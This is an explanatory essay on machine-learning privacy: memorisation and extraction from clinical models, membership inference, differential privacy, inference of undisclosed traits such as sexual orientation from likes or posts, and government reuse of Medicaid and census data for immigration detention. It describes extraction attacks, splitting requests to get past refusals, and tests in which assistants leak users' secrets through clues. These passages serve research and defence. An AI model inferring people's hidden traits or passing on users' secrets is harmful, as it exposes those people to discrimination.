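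The model also copied text from its training data. With a prompt of 50 tokens (short pieces of text), 2.3% of its answers repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the training record. With 500 tokens, 28% did. Without the extra training, 7% of the model's answers to the longer prompts did the same, presumably because medical notes are full of stock phrases, so not all of the repetition was memorisation. In 10,000 answers, the researchers found 3,192 identifying details that matched the patient's notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places.

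The researchers had deliberately left in identifying details that a hospital would normally remove from the records. Removing them would have helped only partly. When the researchers read 200 answers that overlapped with the original notes, they found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed, although 23 of these were only the patient's sex, which a model could easily guess. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including addictions and family tragedies, which such software would leave in because they don't count as identifiers.

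Stopping the training before the model overfit would not have prevented the copying either. Copying increased sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnoses for new patients kept improving until the seventh, so a developer who kept the most accurate version would have kept one that copied. A good result on a membership test also does not rule out extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could identify a text as training data and how easily the model could be made to repeat it.

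### Tests on models of health records

Many health forecasting models produce medical codes instead of sentences, and recent tests have found much less leakage from them. The main difficulty in testing is telling memorisation from medical knowledge. If a model forecasts HIV for a patient whose blood test shows very few of certain immune cells, it may be using a general link between that result and HIV rather than a memorised record of the patient.

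In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a large public set of hospital records without names. They looked for cases in which more than 30% of the future records it generated for a patient contained a sensitive diagnosis. They found none when they gave the model only basic demographic facts. When they gave it the first 50 codes of each patient's record, they found 202 such cases for mental illness, and the forecast was right in 72% of them. The model's confidence did not differ significantly between patients in the training data and other patients.

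The researchers flagged the case of a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The model forecast alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. They saw nothing in the prompt to justify this and suspected memorisation, but falls are common among heavy drinkers, so the case is weak evidence of it. The researchers also advise extra care with patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset, because a leak about them would be easier to trace to a person.

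Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, got round the ambiguity by comparing patients in the training data with patients left out of it. They trained a model on 228,508 people from MIMIC-IV and asked it to continue the records of both groups. It predicted the next 100 tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for the training patients. The researchers then gave the most accurate version of the model just enough of each record to distinguish the patient from everyone else, and counted how often it went on to produce a diagnosis of depression. It did so in 16.4% of attempts for training patients with depression and 16.8% for the others with depression, which is no leak at all. (The prompts were short, and a diagnosis that came much later in the record would have escaped the test.)

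For a stricter check, the researchers trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record, so medical knowledge could not help predict it. The model recovered the label slightly better than chance for training patients (AUC 0.549) and no better than chance for the rest (AUC 0.500). The test works, because a model that the researchers had overfitted on just 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly.

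Tests of membership inference on language models have found similarly weak signals. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records. The attack had an AUC of 0.54 and found about 1.5% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for guessing. In the example of the HIV clinic, it would flag 15 patients and 990 other people. Hayes and colleagues used far more computing power, training over 4,000 models to attack language models with up to a billion weights, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions.

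These results are reassuring about models that are trained on very large datasets with only a few passes over each record, and that users can query without seeing the weights. The overfitted model and the Yale experiment show that there is more reason for concern when a hospital trains a model with many passes over the records of a few thousand of its own patients. Average results can also hide a serious leak about a few people.

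### A limit that holds against every attack

Even if one attack on a model fails, a better one may succeed later. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting what anyone can learn from the presence of one person's record, whatever method they use.

Let D be a dataset that includes Marta's record, and D′ the same dataset without it. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, so it can produce different models from the same data. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give Marta a score above 30%. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

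Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one person can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

Suppose a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attacker thinks Marta's record is as likely to be in the data as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Training was at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely to produce that model with her record as without it. By Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the odds by that ratio, so they can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%. An attacker who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows, and for an attacker starting from even odds it is 99.3% at ε = 5. The ε values also add up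 across models that use the same records, so two models with ε = 1 may together have ε = 2, which raises the limit from 73% to 88%.

*Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (Rahimian, Panny and Joshi, 2026) uses a hypothetical patient to show how differential privacy can limit financial harm. The patient has a heart condition that adds two percentage points to the risk of a stroke costing $30,000. An insurer that discovered the condition would raise the premium by $600. If the patient joins a clinical trial whose results are differentially private with ε = 1, the paper calculates that the insurer could justify an increase of only about $5. The $5 limit covers only what the insurer learns from the patient's participation, not what the trial shows about strokes in general.

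### What the noise costs

Developers usually make neural networks differentially private through noisy gradient training. A gradient is the set of small changes to the weights that would make the model fit a record better. In ordinary training, the software averages the gradients of a batch of records and uses the average to change the weights. The private version calculates each record's gradient separately and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, to limit how much any one patient's record can change the model. It then adds enough random noise to mask any one patient's contribution before changing the weights. The software repeats this thousands of times and tracks how much of the privacy budget it has used.

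This takes more computing power and makes the model less accurate. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, these drawbacks have limited its use in practice, and ordinary measures against overfitting often offer a better balance, though without a guarantee.

Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy more for small groups. Suppose the health authority protects its table by randomly adding or subtracting about one patient, which is roughly what ε = 1 requires. One extra emergency admission changes the share from 40% to 40.2% in a row where 200 of 500 patients had one, but from 40% to 60% in a row where 2 of 5 did. Noise added to gradients has a similar effect. Thousands of patients with diabetes push the model's weights in a similar direction and outweigh the noise, but five patients with a rare disease are too few to do so. The model also fits these five badly, so their gradients tend to be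 large and the software shrinks them more. Preventing memorisation therefore harms forecasts most for the people whose records the model is most likely to memorise.

In medicine, lower accuracy can injure people. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials with differentially private versions of their warfarin model. A privacy budget of ε = 1 or less stopped the attack from revealing patients' genes. But at any budget up to 5, the model's doses raised the risk of death, stroke or bleeding, to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the usual practice of starting everyone on the same dose. The dataset was small and the methods predate noisy gradient training, so the figure is weak evidence about models trained on millions of records. Still, given this risk, a hospital might reasonably refuse to add enough noise to protect its patients' privacy.

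Rahimian and colleagues say that large-scale uses of differential privacy in healthcare are still rare, and mention Israel's release of national birth registry data as a possible exception. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that when a model cannot be both accurate and private, the best answer may be to restrict who can use it. NHS England does this with Foresight by keeping the model inside its secure research environment.

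## Predicting facts that people never disclosed

A model can expose people who were never in its training data, even if it leaks nothing about that data. The supermarket's pregnancy forecasts could expose Alice this way. Such a forecast is inferred data, like Marta's score, but it may concern something that is already true and that the person has chosen to hide.

### Why refusing consent does not help

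Suppose Daniel, who uses a social network, is gay and has not told his family. He leaves the network's optional profile field for sexual orientation blank, but 2,000 other men fill it in, and 5% of them say they are gay. Half of these gay men follow the page of a certain television series, compared with 5% of the other men.

| Men who filled in the field | Follow the page | Do not follow it | Total |
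|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not gay | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| All | 145 | 1,855 | 2,000 |

Daniel follows the page. Of the 145 volunteers who do, 50 are gay, so the network's estimate for Daniel rises from 5% to 34%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(gay | follows) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34

An estimate of 34% still means Daniel is probably not gay. If he also followed a second page that was ten times as popular among gay men as among other men, the estimate would reach 84%, provided the two clues are independent within each group. Most real clues are much weaker, but a model can combine hundreds of them.

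Daniel's refusal made almost no difference. If he had filled in the field, the estimate for men who follow the page would have been 51 out of 146, or 35%. To protect himself, he would have to stop following that page and every other page that reveals the answer he withheld, without knowing which ones they are. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) argues that with machine learning in general, people cannot anticipate which of their data need protecting, because seemingly irrelevant details can be revealing.

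The men who leave the field blank may also differ from those who fill it in. For example, gay men who hide their orientation may avoid the page, which would make the table's estimate wrong for them. Such an error would offer little protection, because a straight man who likes the series gets the same 34% estimate and may suffer the same consequences.

### From Facebook likes to faces

The best-known demonstration of this used Facebook "likes", the clicks users make to show that they enjoy a page or a post. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through an app, many of whom had also taken psychological tests. They summarized each person's likes in at most 100 numbers, based on which likes tend to occur together. They then trained simple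 models to predict traits from these numbers and tested each model on volunteers they had left out of its training.

The AUC, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.95 for telling Black from white Americans, 0.88 for telling gay from straight men, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, and only 0.60 for predicting whether someone's parents had separated. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The predictions relied on weaker but more popular clues, such as liking Britney Spears.

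These figures are easily misread as the share of people the model classified correctly. In the study, 4.3% of men were labelled as gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.88 can flag about half of the gay men and 5% of the others, much as in Daniel's case. Only about 31% of the men flagged would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such a prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life even if it was wrong.

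Personality is harder to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two reviews of earlier studies that found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between predicted and measured traits. At a correlation of 0.3, the predictions account for only 9% of the variation in a trait between people.

In 2018, Wang and Kosinski published a more disputed study, which used photographs from an American dating site. Their model could tell gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.81 from one photograph per man, and they suggested that hormones before birth might have shaped the men's faces. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied that the model might instead have relied on glasses, beards, make-up and camera angles. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in several of these habits. Their explanation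 seems more plausible. People choose dating photographs to attract a partner, so the model might do much worse on passport photographs, but it would still threaten people who post pictures like those on dating sites elsewhere.

### Guesses from ordinary text

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers to train their models, but a language model has already learned many associations between words and kinds of people, so anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask what kind of person wrote them.

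In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight facts about each, such as age, location and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one of the paper's examples, someone complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The researchers estimate that using the model cost a hundredth as much as paying people to do the same work.

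The average user is probably less exposed than this suggests. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They didn't know the true answers, so they labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments and searching the web, then kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. They therefore tested GPT-4 on facts that a patient person could also find.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, had better evidence of users' real age and sex, because the 208 Reddit users they studied had stated both in the tags beside their usernames. They removed comments that directly revealed the answer. Their system, built on GPT-4o, was still right 84.6% of the time, counting an age range as correct if it included the user's age. It typically based a guess on about 3% of a user's posts. Deleting those posts reduced its success much more than deleting the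 same number at random, so people could partly protect themselves if they knew which posts to remove.

Posts about other subjects can also reveal people's political views. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by their non-political posts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on a debating site, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The Reddit users were popular commenters in two partisan forums, and moderate voters would presumably be harder to tell apart.

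Models predict undisclosed facts more accurately for some groups than for others. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated demographic facts about themselves, then had a version of Llama 3.3 predict those facts from the rest. It scored an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. However, it got the gender of only half of the women right, compared with 89% of the men, and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Overall, it got the gender of about 76% of users right, while always answering "male" would have been right for 66%.

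The researchers read 600 of Llama's explanations for its answers. Questions about software or finance often led it to answer "male", and fluent English led it to place Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. The model might therefore record a female engineer in Lahore as an American man. Her real gender and country would stay private from the model, but if an advertiser used that profile to decide who sees a job offer, she could miss the offer because of a false guess.

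Personal traits are harder to predict from short samples. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether two podcast speakers were of the same sex or age group, using about 200 words from one speaker and a longer sample from the other. Without audio, the models did little better than chance on age. For speakers in different episodes, the best model was wrong about whether their sex matched about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

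Most of these tests concern facts such as age and sex, which many people don't mind sharing. There is less evidence about illness. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guesses about mental health were right 74.6% of the time, but the 240 conversations were synthetic, and the figure covers only the facts the model tried to infer. Real patients may leave out clues that the synthetic conversations contain.

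Removing obvious identifiers helps only partly. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deleted place names, ages and similar details but left slang and local habits. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Companies could train their models to refuse requests to infer personal details, but in 2023 Google's models refused only 10.7% of them, the highest rate in the test. Lermen and colleagues, who matched pseudonymous accounts to real people, doubt that refusals can solve the problem, because an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking requests to summarise, search and rank.

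### Clues that an assistant passes on

An AI assistant can also reveal a user's secret while helping them. Suppose a user with diabetes asks an assistant to arrange a work trip. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but it asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the coordinator infers that the user has diabetes.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants' replies reveal users' secrets. It used ten invented users, each with a secret such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. Five current assistants received the user's stored memories and a routine task that did not require revealing the secret. A second model then read the replies and guessed what the user was hiding. When told to protect privacy, three of the assistants directly named the secret in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet in 16% to 25% of cases,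 at least one of five replies contained enough clues for the second model to include the secret among its top three guesses. These rates exclude secrets the model would have guessed without any clues.

The test overstates the risk of any single message, because one revealing reply out of five was enough to count as a leak. But it shows that checking messages for forbidden words would miss most of what these three assistants gave away.

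### Forecasting the course of a life

Some researchers want to forecast whole lives from administrative records. In an earlier project, 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes for families in a long-running study, mostly with little accuracy. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* that more detailed data would make such predictions more accurate. They used Danish registers covering about six million people, with day-by-day entries on jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as Foresight does with a medical history.

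The life2vec model predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That was about 11% better than the alternatives, but its predictions about any one person were still very uncertain.

The personality test is closer to Daniel's case. Danish registers don't record whether someone is outgoing, but a panel of volunteers had answered questions such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. Life2vec predicted the volunteers' answers from their register entries better than random guessing would. Nearly everyone in Denmark is in the registers, so the same model could roughly estimate how outgoing people are even if they never saw the questionnaire. The researchers did not suggest using it this way.

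Delphi-2M, a disease model that Shmatko and colleagues trained on data from UK Biobank volunteers, also worked in Denmark without retraining. Among British participants, its average AUC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. The researchers also gave it people's records up to the age of 60 and had it simulate one future for each person. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for forecasts based only on age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. A single routine blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did.

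Delphi-2M is much better at forecasting how many people will fall ill than at forecasting who. The rates it predicted for groups closely matched the number of cases that occurred. If it gives 1,000 people a 10% risk of a disease, about 100 of them should develop it, but the prediction doesn't show which 100. This is of limited use to a patient deciding whether to retire early, but an insurer with a million customers can set prices by group rates without being right about any one customer.

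Predictions from a more recent model are still uncertain. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a model, trained on long-running surveys, that correctly predicted both a person's next life event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time. It was less accurate for people in their twenties, when jobs, homes and relationships change often. When the next event was death, the model predicted death in 29.8% of cases and a medical diagnosis in nearly all the others.

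### Whether a guess can violate privacy

Suppose that Daniel's network sells advertisers access to men it has classified as likely to be gay. A dating service buys the access, and Daniel's parents see its advertisements on the family computer. Scholars disagree about whether anyone has violated Daniel's privacy and, if so, at what point.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), differential privacy researchers Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues argue that treating inference as a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". Their example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. But scientists discovered the link before he was born, without any data about him, so their research cannot have violated his privacy.

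An older approach to privacy compared what an attacker believed about someone before and after a study came out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that, by this standard, even telling the world that smoking causes cancer would count as a violation. This is why differential privacy instead compares what a study reveals with and without a person's record.

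The US Census Bureau had begun to add noise to its statistics. Kenny and colleagues used the noisy statistics to predict the ethnicity of 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses, and the predictions were as accurate as those made without the added noise. They took this to suggest that the noise might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues defended the bureau, replying that the noise was meant to protect census records while preserving general patterns. They added that a prediction of this kind is not about the individual, since it changes if the voter moves or takes a new surname.

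They are right about the table of 2,000 volunteers. It would have been almost the same with Daniel in it, and it did him no harm until the network looked up which pages he follows and sold the result. The smoking example doesn't justify those later steps, because a country can let scientists study smoking and still forbid employers to search for smokers. It is also hard to accept that a prediction is not about Daniel when the network attaches it to his account and his parents see the consequences.

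*Predictive Privacy, or the Risk of Secondary Use of Trained ML Models* (Mühlhoff, 2023) uses the term "predictive privacy" for protecting people against predictions of their personal information, including people whose data was not used to train the model. On this view, the network violated Daniel's privacy when it made the estimate, whether or not he is gay and whether or not anyone saw an advertisement. Mühlhoff would regulate the trained model even before anyone applies it, because its owner, a thief or a new owner could use it to make predictions about almost anybody.

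This would protect Daniel without requiring him to discover what the network had done. The difficulty is that it covers so much. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is probably cancer is also predicting personal information, and Delphi-2M gives its owner the power to do so for millions of people. Any workable rule would have to separate these uses from the network's, which means judging the purpose of a prediction as well as the fact that someone made it. (A later section deals with limits on reusing trained models.)

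Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed such a test in 2019, calling it a right to reasonable inferences. In Zaman and Garimella's summary, they argued that European law gives people rights over the data collected about them but very little protection against what organisations infer. Under their proposal, an organisation would have to show, before drawing a high-risk inference, that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to an acceptable purpose, and that the method is reliable. People could also challenge an inference afterwards.

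The network would probably fail this test. About two-thirds of the men with a 34% estimate are not gay, and selling advertisements is a poor reason to investigate anyone's sexuality. If the model were more accurate, Daniel would be protected only if a regulator found the data or the purpose unacceptable. The right to challenge the inference would help him less, because he would first have to find out about the inference and might then have to discuss his orientation with the network.

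Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which it is shared. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without allowing the doctor to tell an employer. Gajavalli and colleagues see two weaknesses in the theory. It deals with meaningful facts, such as a person's age, and leaves out facts that someone could infer from other data. It also relies on existing norms, so a harmful practice may count as acceptable once everyone is used to it.

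The first weakness seems fixable. Huang and colleagues' test of assistants builds on contextual integrity and counts it as a violation if the travel coordinator can work out that the user has diabetes. Similarly, one could treat "probably gay" as information that the network passed to an advertiser, and that Daniel's parents should have heard from him or not at all. The second weakness is more serious, because social networks have sold targeted advertising for so long that many users expect it.

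### Notices and sensitive data

Many privacy laws rely on notices that tell people what an organisation collects, so they can decide whether to agree. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that this approach fails when organisations infer facts that people never disclosed. The American retailer Target used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant. These customers knew that Target could see what they bought, but not that it could work out from this that they were pregnant. A more honest notice would not solve the problem, because a company often cannot say in advance what its models will be able to infer.

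*Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) describes a similar gap in American law, which still treats information as something that a person hands over, even though people never hand over inferred data. This also makes it harder to prove the concrete injury that courts require, as people wrongly marked as potential terrorists found in the TransUnion case.

Solove's second argument concerns sensitive data. Many laws give extra protection to facts about health, religion or sexual orientation. Daniel never stated his orientation, so a law that protects only stated facts would not help him. If the law protects any data from which someone could infer his orientation, it has to cover his taste in television and, before long, nearly everything a company holds. Solove concludes that it becomes almost impossible to determine which data are sensitive.

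Some of Solove's evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that researchers correctly inferred party affiliation from Facebook likes 85% of the time, but that figure is the AUC reported by Kosinski and colleagues, not the share of correct guesses. He also describes European law as requiring people to opt in, although consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data there. Neither point weakens the case against legal categories of sensitive data, because even a mediocre model can produce a list of probable gay men from data that no one would call sensitive.

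Sensitive categories could still limit what organisations may infer and do. A law could forbid the network to estimate anyone's sexual orientation for advertising, whatever data it used, and no one would have to decide whether following a television series is sensitive. Regulators would need to inspect the models, because a company could give the same group of men a neutral label such as "segment 12". Gajavalli and colleagues mention an example of Solove's that also supports rules about use. A religious leader may want everyone to know about their faith but still need protection from people who would use it to discriminate against them.

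## Health, census and aid records used to find people for detention

Governments that want to detain people can often get their names and addresses from another part of the state, so they rarely need to guess private information. The cases below range from genocide to immigration enforcement and are not morally alike, but in each one officials used information collected for everyday purposes to find people or to choose whom to detain. Only some of the cases involved a forecasting model.

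### Wartime registers and the census

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident, listing their address and religion. In early 1941 the German occupiers ordered Jews to register at municipal offices. Clerks could compare the registrations with the cards, so failing to register was risky. The Germans and their collaborators later killed about 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, or 73%.

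In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson compared the Dutch death rate with rates of about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. They believe the Dutch registers explain part of the difference. The comparison can't show how large a part, because the Netherlands also had a harsher occupation government than its neighbours, a cooperative police force and few places to hide. The Dutch resistance thought the cards mattered enough to set fire to Amsterdam's registry in March 1943.

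The US Census Bureau had promised that answers to the 1940 census would be confidential. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, down to single blocks in some cities. The army used these counts to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast, most of them American citizens.

The army managed the internment of people of Japanese ancestry largely with census tables that gave totals for groups and contained no names. Such totals, usually considered safe, are enough when a government means to detain everyone of a certain ancestry, because soldiers only need to know which streets to go to. Congress lifted census confidentiality in March 1942, and Seltzer and Anderson later found that the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in August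 1943, more than a year after the internment began.

### The Medicaid agreement

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states run it and send patients' records to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Immigrants without legal status cannot enrol in federal Medicaid. They still appear in the records because Medicaid pays hospitals for emergency care regardless of the patient's status, and some states insure these immigrants with their own money, as Axios explains in *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025).

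Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had a policy of not using this data. But in June 2025, CMS gave ICE's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), the names, addresses and immigration status of millions of people in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Some officials objected internally. On 9 July the agencies signed a formal agreement that gave ICE direct access to databases on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. ICE mainly wanted current addresses, but CMS appeared to have given it "unfettered access" to all information about every patient, including citizens, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District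 of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025).

The government gave two different reasons why DHS needed the data. According to UConn Digital Journalism (2026), it first said DHS would make sure that people on Medicaid were "lawfully entitled" to it. Checking eligibility is close to the states' purpose in collecting the records. In a later memo, ICE argued that it needed up-to-date addresses to enforce immigration law. It added that immigrants generally have to report their addresses to DHS anyway, so those in the country unlawfully had little claim to keep their addresses from the department.

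A group of states led by California, eventually numbering 22, sued. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of the states' data for immigration enforcement because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation. After the agencies wrote one, Chhabria called their documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted the core of them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 29 December.

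The government's legal case was strong. A federal statute requires any agency to give DHS, on request, its information on the "identity and location of aliens", whatever purpose the agency collected it for. The Privacy Act did not prevent this, because it covers only citizens and permanent residents and has an exception for law enforcement. A policy had protected patients, but a new administration could withdraw it if it gave reasons.

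Chhabria limited what CMS could share while the case continued. For people not lawfully living in the country, it could share citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. It could not share medical details, or any data about citizens and permanent residents. If CMS could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share any of it.

*Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) quotes the health policy organisation KFF, which doubted that anyone could pick out people without lawful status if the government's data resembled what researchers see. A file that marks someone as a noncitizen doesn't show whether they have lawful status, because the same mark would cover a refugee, a student on a visa and a nurse who has been a permanent resident for twenty years.

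### The file of 7 January

The older, stricter injunction expired on 5 January 2026. Two days later, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

The states spent more than two months trying to find out what data ICE had received. The correspondence, quoted in the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), shows that the government was unsure about its own data. On 6 February, its lawyers replied that a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present. On 20 February, they wrote that ICE had based its requests on its own removal cases but was still working out who was in the "large and complex" dataset. In March, they said that CMS had supplied data on people its database listed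 as noncitizens, a far larger group than the people ICE is trying to deport. They promised that ICE would delete the data and said that the data had not been added to any enforcement database.

At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, as Adlin (2026) reports in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Judge Chhabria warned that the government would lose the use of the data if it could not handle it carefully. In late May, the judge also paused the sharing of the data after officials admitted that CMS had shared more than the order allowed.

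In July the Justice Department disclosed that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same Medicaid dataset it had sent in January, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. An ICE official, Alberto Briseno, said staff had deleted it and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January original. Briseno could not promise that ICE had found "every possible variation of the file". Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, also reported that ICE had sent the January dataset over a Microsoft Teams chat to Palantir, a data analytics company that builds software for the agency. When the states asked how the government had made sure that contractors no longer had the data, it answered that someone had deleted the file from the chat. That would not remove a copy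 that a Palantir employee had already saved.

All of this could happen without bad faith. Officials can easily send a spreadsheet that is then hard to recall. The court's careful list of permitted fields also depended on officials who could not say which people were in their own file.

On 3 September 2026 Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's (*California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). The judge was unsure about people with DACA status, a protection from deportation for some immigrants who came as children, and told the two sides to agree on the order's scope, according to Law360 (*Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

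Other courts have ruled differently on similar transfers. In June 2026 a judge temporarily stopped Tennessee from giving immigration authorities information on hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children in a healthcare programme (ABC News, *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now*, 2026). In September a New York judge refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the non-profits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). In November a judge ordered New York City to hand over records that the federal government had subpoenaed on people staying in a Bronx homeless shelter (Scripps News, *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC*, 2026).

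### ELITE and the address score

Palantir also built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), the tool that shows most clearly what ICE can do with addresses. The news site 404 Media obtained its user guide, and Cox (2026), in *USA*, describes how the tool works. An officer sees a map of people whom ICE might deport. Selecting one opens a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and full address. The address has a confidence score out of 100, based on its source and how recent it is. Two examples in the guide are 98.95 and 77.25.

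The score estimates where a person lives, not what the person will do. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that ELITE predicts crime or dangerousness. It is still a forecasting model, because it estimates something that ICE does not know for certain. Health and benefits records are well suited to estimating a person's current address. Marta would tell her clinic when she moved house so that she kept receiving her appointment letters, but she might tell no other public office for years.

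If a score of 77.25 meant a 77.25% chance that the address was right, officers who visited 100 such addresses would find the wrong household at about 23 of them. The government has published nothing on ELITE's error rate, so it is unknown whether the scores are that accurate. Probably the best argument for the score is that an accurate one could, in principle, spare people a mistaken raid if officers used it to check an address before they knocked.

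ICE officers have also used ELITE to choose neighbourhoods. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the tool's guide describes a heat map and target lists that officers can export. It also indicates that officers may need to turn off normal safeguards in "special operations" against predefined groups of immigrants. In sworn testimony, officers have described looking for "target rich" areas.

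IBTimes UK, drawing on court testimony, describes one such operation in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. ELITE had highlighted the neighbourhood, where many farmworkers live. Officers waited outside an apartment complex in three unmarked vehicles. They stopped a van taking a woman to work, broke its window, pulled her out and scanned her face with a second app, which returned two different names. They detained her and about 35 other people that day. One officer testified that a team of nine to twelve had been told to make eight arrests a day. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that the pattern of warrantless arrests in Oregon violated the Constitution.

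The officers evidently didn't know who the woman was when they stopped her. A hypothetical example shows why such a map puts neighbours at risk. Suppose 400 people live in a complex and the map places 30 targets there, each with an 80% chance of living at the address. About 24 of them would actually live there. If officers stopped residents at random as they left for work, only about 6% of those stopped would be people they were looking for. Even perfectly accurate address scores would not protect the other 94%.

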